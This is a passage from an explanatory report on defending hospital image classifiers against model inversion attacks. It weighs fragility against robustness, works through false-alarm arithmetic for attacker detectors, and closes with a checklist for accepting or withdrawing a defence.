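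There is better evidence that fragility can protect a model. Torp and colleagues trained ten networks, randomly assigning half to a method that rewards non-robust features. Attack accuracy averaged 84 per cent for the ordinary networks and 6.5 per cent for the fragile ones. This is the fragile method that Smith and colleagues tested, and their changes to PPA did not improve the attack against it on FaceScrub with ResNet-152. But altering each pixel by a hundred-thousandth of the brightness range cut that model's accuracy from 94.1 to 11.9 per cent, so it would be a poor choice for the hospitals if they sold diagnoses to customers who might tamper with a scan.

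Most classifiers give up little robustness in this trade because they have little to begin with. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, and even the largest of the three changes is smaller than one level. At the usual test size of about eight levels, accuracy was already close to zero for every model in the first study, defended or not. The conflict is more serious for the hospitals because they also plan to use adversarial training against doctored scans, and that training made leakage worse as measured by the second judge. They should run the inversion test on the final model, with every defence in place.

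### The cost to honest users

The hospitals need the detection rate for each disease, but they may not have enough test scans to measure it for rare ones. If the defended model finds a disease in eight of ten test scans, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Some inversion defences also inflate the model's confidence on diseases outside its list, so the hospitals should check that too.

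Defences that accuse people have a further cost. Suppose a detector watches 100 participants, one of whom is an attacker. It catches an attacker 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags an honest participant 5 per cent of the time. In one round it can expect 0.9 true alarms from the attacker and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 false ones from everyone else, so the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 4.95} \approx 0.15 .$$

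Even with a 90 per cent detection rate, only about 15 per cent of alarms would point to the attacker. To make half the alarms true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent. With ten hospitals, one of them an attacker, two thirds of the alarms would be true at the original rates. Every alarm would be false if all ten were honest, which is the most likely case.

False alarms also add up over rounds. Nine honest hospitals would produce about nine in 20 rounds. Waiting for a second alarm before acting helps if the errors are independent. In that case, among the 100 participants, 77 per cent of those flagged in both of two rounds would be attackers. But the errors often won't be independent, because a hospital with unusual patients has those patients in every round.

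### A checklist for accepting or withdrawing a defence

The hospitals should write down their limits before testing, including the highest attack accuracy and the largest drop in detection they will accept for each disease. They should set a strict leakage limit for any model they distribute, because they can't add protection to a copy somebody has already taken, whereas they can replace a weak defence on their own server within a day.

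Accept a defence only if:

- the published attack succeeds against an undefended model trained on the same kind of scan;
- the defended model leaks clearly less than the undefended one when both face the strongest attack available, by more than the difference between repeated training runs;
- someone outside the design team has tried to break it with full knowledge of how it works, combining changes to the attack;
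- it holds against both a GAN and a diffusion model;
- two differently trained judges and a human matching test agree that it helps;
- the detection rate for every disease stays within the limit, on enough scans to be sure;
- it works alongside the other protections in use, especially secure aggregation and adversarial training;
- for a detector, a named person has time to investigate the expected number of false alarms.

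Withdraw it, or test it again from the first step, if:

- a new attack brings leakage above the agreed limit;
- the hospitals retrain the model, change its design or add a disease with very few patients;
- a secret that the defence relies on, such as a class key, gets out;
- staff have started to ignore its alarms;
- a general protection now blocks the same attack at a lower cost to patients.
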